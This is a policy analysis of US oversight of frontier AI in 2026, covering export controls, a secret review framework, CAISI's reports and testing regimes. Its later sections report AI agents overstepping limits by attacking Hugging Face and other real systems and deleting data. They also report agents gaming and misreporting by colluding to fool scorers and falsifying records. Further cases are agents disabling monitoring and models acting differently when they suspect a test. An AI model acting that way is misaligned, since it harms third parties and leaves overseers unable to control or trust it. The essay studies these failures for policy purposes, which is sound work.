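Lutnick relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let the Commerce Department notify a company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

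Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. In it, Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to foreign nationals in general and didn't explain what military-intelligence use he had in mind. The second lets an agency put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

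Even if the models fall under those provisions, the rules apply only if someone exports them. Under the regulations, a company that "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. An Anthropic engineer who handles the model's weights has probably received the technology, but a customer who only queries the model never sees the weights or the code. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

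The department could reply that foreign companies can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers, so access may eventually amount to a transfer. It could also argue that some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But the letter covered the models as a whole and named no particular answers. The order therefore seems lawful as applied to the weights, but doubtful as applied to ordinary customers' access. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended, and no court appears to have ruled.

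### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 model. On 26 June it instead gave access to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had requested the limited release. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

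Officials don't need a statute to make a request, and they do not appear to have cited one. They also didn't publish a failed test. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the company's own tests, in which the strongest version found bugs in two web browsers and some components of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI put the model below its own "critical" threshold for hacking. The company accepted the arrangement but wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

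Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its limits voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had good reason to expect that refusing would harm it more than a short delay. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reportedly refused a similar request and then lost both models worldwide. On 8 July the administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

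### The unpublished framework

Both interventions preceded the review process in Executive Order 14409, which the agencies had until 1 August to design. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

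Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group narrowed its request to four subjects, including the framework, the identity of the "trusted partners" who get models early, and the legal authority for the scheme.

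The government answered on 30 October with a letter withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of the records was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

The government cited three exemptions to withhold the framework. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 mostly protects legal advice and internal discussion. Using Exemption 1 seems inconsistent with the report that the framework was unclassified, unless officials classified part of it or the report was wrong. Exemption 5 usually covers advice given before a decision, so it doesn't clearly apply to a finished policy. A judge may still accept the government's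 reasons, but for now the companies under review have seen more of the rules than the public has.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI could have supplied some of the missing evidence. But by 9 June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the instruction to fears that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

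In November ABC News was still reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad, because NIST has since listed new guidance and the assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Officials most likely either meant the pause to cover only American models or soon made an exception for Chinese ones, but they haven't published the instruction, so outsiders can't tell which.

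The halt also can't explain why CAISI had already published no full report on an American model since December 2024. The halt made that silence official just as the government began restricting those models.

Even CAISI's assessments of Chinese models have narrowed. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek measured how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives, and the Action Plan called for more such work. In an August letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked why such findings no longer appeared. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had already complained about the wider halt in publishing. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he accepts the NSA's role but wants CAISI to publish "to the extent possible", because companies and researchers use its results.

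Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was dismissed as CAISI director in April. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says people attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

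Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff now have informal instructions to report to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and a published report would be one of the few ways to notice that findings had been softened.

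In September, after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems over the summer, Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the pact, according to ABC News. It had responded to a reported jailbreak in June by cutting off everyone's access to two models, so the seriousness of the events doesn't easily explain the milder response in September.

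| Act in 2026 | Legal authority | Evidence the government published |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to CAISI reports, June | Officials' control over an agency that Congress hasn't written into law | None needed; no model was at issue |
| Fable and Mythos order, June | Export regulations and a statute on emerging technology | None |
| GPT-5.6 limits, June and July | None cited; a request | None |
| Review framework, August | Executive Order 14409, voluntary for developers | No threshold and no result |
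| Safety pact, September | None needed; a voluntary promise | None |

### Why keep a test secret?

One argument for secrecy is that published findings can help attackers. If testers publish a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, they are in effect giving attackers instructions. A detailed account of what a model can do against a particular kind of network would help a criminal choose both a tool and a target.

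The other concern is that developers who know the questions can train a model on the answers, either deliberately or by collecting training data that happens to include them. The score then no longer measures the model's ability. CAISI found signs of this with GLM-5.2, whose developer claimed coding ability between that of two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

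The gap grew from 6 points to 36. The gap with Opus 4.8 grew less, from 12 points to 19, and the two tests measure somewhat different skills, so training on public questions may explain only part of the increase. The increase is still a good reason for a government to keep some test questions secret.

The need to keep test tasks secret isn't a good reason to keep everything else secret. When CAISI used a private test, it published the scores, the margins of error and a description of the test, and withheld only the tasks. Schools do much the same when they hide an exam paper until the day but publish the syllabus and the marks.

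Whether to keep the threshold secret is harder to judge. A developer that knows the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid review. Secrecy prevents that, but a developer can still avoid a voluntary review by not asking for one. Secrecy does less to keep information from attackers, because companies advertise their models' hacking scores. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much output.

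### Speed, and what it justifies

The strongest argument for discretion is speed. Lutnick acted three days after Fable's release, while a new regulation would have taken months. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said, waiting for the August framework would have been reckless. The Center for American Progress strongly opposes the present arrangements, but it accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that another administration might have done the same.

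The order's speed also made it clumsy. Because it applied to foreign nationals and took effect immediately, Anthropic cut off Americans as well, including defenders who were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. The letter also didn't describe the problem, so Anthropic could hardly fix it quickly.

An emergency justifies acting before the evidence is complete, but not saying nothing once the emergency is over. By December, the controls had been gone for five months.

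### Nobody can check the standard

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get a model released. This criticism carries some weight because it comes from a think tank on the political right, and it fits the June record. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to measure how good a model is at hacking, but the order against Fable depended on a different question, whether someone could get around its safeguards. No developer can rule that out, so if the government withdrew a model whenever someone jailbroke it, no models would remain on sale.

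The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, on its reading of the order, the NSA's director both sets and applies the classified threshold. If the NSA's benchmark contained an error, such as a task that a faulty set-up made impossible to complete, no outsider could find it. UK AISI found cheating in all its own evaluations of hacking ability, so such errors are a practical concern.

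It isn't clear that the officials named in the order make the decisions. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing the tests, yet that department took Fable off the market. It also reports that CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the tests, has lost a third of its staff. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon had taken its warning to Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

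### Could the decisions be political?

There is some evidence that the government's dispute with Anthropic influenced the export order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit a comparable model, and it restored Anthropic's after less than three weeks. Anthropic got an order and OpenAI only a request, but by most accounts Anthropic had already refused a request. These events are consistent with officials worrying about hacking and losing patience with one company, but also with officials being glad of an excuse. Telling which is true would require comparing the test results for both models, if there are any.

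The Center for American Progress asks readers to imagine an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that any administration has done this, but under the present rules nobody would find out if one did.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

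The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that would leave the secret benchmarks in place. The first is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts and already have secure facilities and technical staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision.

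Second, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria that define trusted partners by what they do. A hospital network or a power company could then see whether it qualified.

Publishing the criteria is the easier change to support. Attackers would learn almost nothing from the criteria, and an official who favoured a friend would have to explain why the friend met them. Using independent assessors would catch technical errors but do less about political pressure. The assessors' centres are independent of AI companies, but many of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. If their findings stayed classified, the public would have to trust two government bodies instead of one. Congress could reduce this problem by having the assessors report to its committees as well.

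A public standard for scoring jailbreaks would fill another gap, because officials could publish a jailbreak's scores without publishing the technique. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover.

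By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first, because weaker models did the same. But the companies writing this scale would face the restrictions, so a government should test it before adopting it.

### The comparison with crash tests

The Associated Press contrasts this kind of review with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration puts dummies in cars, crashes the cars into walls, measures what happens to the dummies and sets national standards. It also publishes the data, so buyers can look up the results and carmakers can dispute them.

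Car crash tests show that a government can publish its methods without ruining the test. A manufacturer that designs a car to do well in a published crash test usually ends up with a safer car, because the same physics applies on the road. Publishing methods works less well for AI, partly because attackers can read the report and adapt. A developer may also block the exact prompts in a published safeguard test and leave similar ones open. And unlike a car, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. The Claude models that UK AISI tested for sabotage could reliably distinguish tests from real use.

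These differences justify hiding the questions and changing them often, but they don't explain why the results should be secret too. CAISI's work on Chinese models is fairly close to a crash-test programme. It tests products that are already available, describes its method, and publishes the scores. Americans can therefore read more official test results for GLM-5.2 than for Fable 5, which has far more American users. Developers' own publications fill part of the gap, and California requires some of them. In the European Union, the AI Office gets a full model report, but the public sees a summary at most.

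### What would persuade each side

Most of the critics don't ask to see the benchmark questions. Budd accepts the NSA's involvement, and the Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the law provided for disclosure and court review. They would have much less to object to if the government published the seven-page framework, gave dated reasons for every restriction, and let an outside assessor confirm that it held every company to the same threshold.

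People who favour secrecy would want evidence that openness is safe. As evidence that it isn't, they could reasonably cite an attack that drew on a published evaluation, or models that do well on published tests and badly on secret ones. CAISI's private software test provides some evidence of such a gap in performance. Nobody appears to have reported an attack that drew on a published evaluation, though researchers could look for one that used CAISI's three assessments since June.

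The Amazon report would be a good place to start, because both sides have made testable claims about it. An assessor with clearance could run the same prompts on Fable 5 as it was on 12 June and on the weaker models Anthropic named. If the weaker models matched Fable 5, the order removed a product from the market for very little gain in security. If they didn't, Anthropic misjudged the danger and Lutnick was right to act. Anthropic has since blocked the technique on Fable, so the main remaining reason for secrecy would be that the technique still works on other models.

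## Which failures neither framing tests for

Under Executive Order 14409, officials measure only how well a model can hack. They don't have to test whether it hacks without being told to, and publishing the government's full review framework wouldn't change that. Consumer agencies seldom act until someone has lost money or privacy, or has died. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI attacked organisations they hadn't been told to attack. Those incidents make it possible to check what each set of rules would have caught.

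### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did instead. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

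Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw they relied on couldn't be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, came across traces of one another on a shared internal service, and began leaving messages there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work of fooling the automated scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. By 11 July, roughly 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

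Accounts of the motive differ. A group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI in August that the agents had been trying to steal an answer key. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They had wrongly concluded that it would disqualify any agent that had reached an answer by the wrong route, so they also studied how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. METR's account is more worrying for testers, because an agent that tampers with the scoring could invalidate any test, including a safety test.

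The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. Representative Casar wrote to OpenAI that none of them alerted a human and that agents had first crossed the company's internet boundary on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the evaluations continued both times. The known damage was modest. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

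### What the rules required in July

| | Did it require a test beforehand? | Of what? | By whom? | Who had to hear about it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No. Review is voluntary, and the framework wasn't final until August | Hacking ability | Security agencies | Nobody |
| Consumer law | Only as support for any safety claims the company made | Whether the claims were true | The company | Nobody, until a subpoena or a lawsuit |
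| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, with lighter tests before a release | Loss of control, including some propensities | The company, usually with outside evaluators before release | The AI Office, within 5 days of the company learning of its model's part in a serious breach |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, but no particular test | Whatever the company chose | The company | The state, if someone was hurt or the model deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk |

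On 8 July, the day US officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, OpenAI started the main ExploitGym experiments, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR. If officials had tested the model's hacking ability, a high score would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have shown whether hundreds of agents would join an attack. The experiments also included a model that OpenAI used only internally, and the order ties government access to a planned release.

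The break-in also happened during a hacking test. People who want more of these tests for national security have to consider the danger of running them with safeguards off.

The EU's Code came closest to requiring the right test. OpenAI has signed it, and the propensities it lists include "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems. But the Commission couldn't enforce the underlying duties until 2 August. A conscientious company could also have missed this behaviour, because it appeared among agents that had impossible tasks and could reach one another, and an evaluator who gives one agent a solvable task won't see it.

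OpenAI's reporting duty in California probably depended on the falsified records. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym's designers wanted to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. OpenAI could still argue that small falsifications meant for an automated scorer didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

A dispute five months earlier had shown how much SB 53 depends on a company's own wording. OpenAI's safety framework promised special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high hacking risk. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A regulator with its own list of required tests wouldn't have had to interpret OpenAI's document.

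Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress from both parties proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). The bill is a national-security response to a loss of control, but officials can't respond to an incident they don't know about, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

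### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, much as Section 5 does nationally. Public nuisance law lets the state act against interference with rights shared by a whole community.

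The complaint accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

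The deception claim is a fairly ordinary use of consumer law. A company made promises about safety, and the state says they were untrue. Hugging Face wasn't a customer who relied on those promises, but the claim concerns the public that heard them. As usual under deception law, a company can avoid liability by promising less.

Public nuisance law is harder to apply. A traditional case involves something like a factory that fouls a neighbourhood's air. California courts have applied the law more broadly, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld much of a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous. Bonta argues that the next loss of control could endanger any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet. Five datasets are weak evidence of such a broad danger, though the complaint also describes attacks on other targets,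 including foreign government databases that hold health information. Nuisance law does suit loss of control better than deception law in one respect, because a judge can order a company to remove a continuing danger regardless of what it has told its customers.

The fines are small by comparison with OpenAI's business. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

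80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is about the value of the free computing credits that METR used in its investigation. A judge could reach a much larger number by counting the people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works, and those orders would matter far more.

The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its safety framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and the Unfair Competition Law lets him sue over breaches of other statutes, so he may still be able to invoke SB 53.

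Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Several nonprofits had filed a broader case four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Its examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. No court appears to have ruled on either complaint.

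Even a complete victory for Bonta might not lead to a propensity evaluation. His complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and treats the attack mainly as a failure of containment and monitoring. OpenAI could obey an order to build stronger test environments without finding out why its agents attacked.

The suit may also affect what developers publish. Boone notes that Bonta uses OpenAI's own reports as evidence, including one that found more capable models harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to publish less. But Bonta also complains about incidents that OpenAI did not disclose, so withholding information carries a legal risk too.

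### Why a hacking score is not enough

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models got into real systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. The models ran without their normal protections against hacking, as is usual in such tests.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
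- Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped once it realised that they were real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

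Anthropic at first treated these incidents mostly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Researchers reran the Mythos 5 episode from chosen points with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

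Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. A rough formula shows why those percentages matter. Over N runs, the expected number of harmful break-ins is

N × p × c × e,

where p is the chance that a model attempts something nobody authorised, c is the chance that an attempt would succeed without barriers, and e is the chance that the barriers fail. A hacking benchmark estimates only c. Suppose a new model raises c from 50% to 60% while p falls from 80% to 30%. The product p × c drops from 40% to 18%, so the new model is less dangerous in this situation even though its hacking score is higher. An update that left c alone and doubled p would make a model twice as dangerous without changing its score.

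UK AISI's own incident supports the same conclusion. Its testers ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges from 25 to 28 July, and UK AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In one case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The developer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and the institute knows of no real harm.

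In a study published on 23 October, UK AISI investigated why Mythos 5 had done this. Researchers replayed the scenario while varying what they told the model about its target, asked it separately about the harm an attack would do, and put newer Claude models in the same position. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate, although it often said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful. The newer models attacked less.

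Mythos 5 would have looked acceptable in a written test of whether it recognises harm, and a hacking benchmark would have shown only that it was skilled. Testers learned what it tends to do by putting it in a situation where it could attack. Results from such tests depend on the details of the situation. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a single figure for a model's "lawlessness" would be misleading.

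Propensity evaluations can fail too. Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models' behaviour gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. OpenAI's agents also looked for ways to cheat when their tasks were impossible. Regulators could require developers to include such tasks in their tests, under strict isolation. Anthropic has since added one to its own tests.

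### Internal use, suspected tests and copied cheating

According to California's complaint, experimental agents inside OpenAI once obtained administrator-level access to critical company systems. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model after the model reached a critical hacking threshold. The pause was a sensible precaution, but OpenAI had set the threshold and decided on the pause itself.

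The sabotage tests in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) address this kind of danger. But UK AISI warns that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its current method might miss them.

Test results are also hard to interpret if a model suspects that it is in a test. Let s be the share of test runs in which it does, r₁ its rate of attack in those runs, and r₂ its rate in the others. The tester observes the average,

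R = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂,

but r₂ is usually the better guide to real use. Suppose two models each attack in 10% of runs when they suspect a test and 50% when they don't. If the older one suspects a test in 20% of runs and the newer one in 70%, their observed rates are 42% and 22%. The newer model looks nearly twice as safe, although it would behave no better outside a test.

In UK AISI's October result, the newer Claude models that attacked less also more often produced text stating that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may be real, but the attack rate alone can't show how much.

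Tests can also exaggerate a risk. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. If they would have held back in a situation they thought was real, the 30% figure overstates the danger. Their statements are weak evidence that they would have held back, since Mythos 5 made much the same statements while attacking real systems.

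Cheating that spreads among agents is harder still to find by testing them one at a time. METR found that in the Hugging Face episode, agents with many different tasks shared ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that began with that agent. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and so already had a reason to cheat, which makes the episode weaker evidence about agents whose tasks can be solved.

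Suppose an agent starts cheating on its own in one run out of 1,000. A tester who runs 100 separate trials has about a 90% chance of seeing no cheating, because 0.999^100 ≈ 0.90. If a company then runs 1,200 agents together, the chance that at least one of them starts is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70,

and the others may copy it. A company that plans to use agents in large groups therefore has to test them in groups.

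The table applies the same questions to these three failures: what test the rules require, who runs it, and who has to be told.

| | US security review | Consumer law | EU Code | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model harms others during internal use | No test without a planned release, and no duty to report | No test, though the company must answer for false claims about its controls | The company runs lighter tests and reports serious harm to the AI Office | The company chooses its tests and, in California, sends the state confidential summaries |
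| A model behaves differently when it suspects a test | No test for this, and no duty to report | A clean result may be enough to support the company's claims | The company must show that its results are a fair guide to real behaviour, and explains them to the AI Office | No specific test; the company reports some deception of its developer |
| Cheating spreads among agents | No test and no duty to report | No test, unless the company makes claims about how its agents work together | The company considers collusion, with no set number of agents, and reports serious harm | No specific test; the company reports only if the result meets the definition of an incident |

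### The case that the gap is small

Someone who thinks hacking tests are enough can point out that a model has to be able to break out before it can do damage that way. Officials can use the test results to decide which models need strong isolation. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Better isolation would also protect people from models whose tendencies nobody has measured.

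Hacking tests can reveal bad tendencies as well. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the task and built a route to the wider internet. UK AISI's incident also began as an ordinary test of hacking ability. In its August account, the institute described what it found as "possible, sustained, and new".

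Governments also address loss of control, and some testing for it already happens. The EU's Code requires companies to assess it, California and New York include it in their definitions of catastrophic risk, and UK AISI studies it directly.

The argument from ability was stronger when few models could break out. Now that several can, a test of ability can't distinguish between them, and officials still need to know which are likely to try. Isolation is worth having, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both intended to isolate their agents. Monitoring is a useful second barrier, and Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

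Hacking tests expose bad behaviour only if someone reads the records. UK AISI reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts after its incident, according to iTnews, and Anthropic eventually searched 481 million. No American rule required Anthropic to do so. A duty to search the records of hacking tests for unauthorised actions, and report any that are found, would be a small addition to any of these regimes.

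The official bodies that name loss of control as a risk have limited means of testing for it. UK AISI can't require developers to hand over a model, California lets companies choose their methods, and the EU relies mainly on the developer's own evaluation. None of the four regimes requires a government body to run a propensity evaluation. The gap is smaller in Europe than in the United States, where the security review omits loss of control.

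### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to give independent researchers access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free computing credits. It received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, which gave it better evidence than any regulator appears to have had. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

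OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates and excluded earlier training incidents, the later compromise of its own systems, and its plans for fixing the problem. It could redact any non-public information, and it allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

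METR wanted other companies to invite investigators after future incidents, and it says this concern affected some of its decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions. It stands by its findings, but an investigator that depends on future invitations has a reason to be tactful, even if it never takes the company's money. METR also had so much material to review that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

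Longer arrangements have followed. METR's agreement with Anthropic over the four incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators on the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

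This access has already been useful. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the fourth of its incidents, which its first search had missed. Researchers who stay inside a company can also study internal models, which the American review may never reach, and see how groups of agents behave in daily work.

According to The Decoder, METR itself has called for independent inquiries that go further and examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misconduct, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, and investigators would need deep access to the company. A company that expects embarrassing findings has good reason to refuse that access.

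The agreements therefore fill part of the gap at the companies that have signed them. They supply expertise that many regulators lack, but developers can decline to sign, and the evaluators cannot stop a release or a dangerous experiment. Legislators could keep the same researchers and give them a legal right to enter after a serious incident, as air-accident investigators have. The company would no longer decide which dates they could examine.
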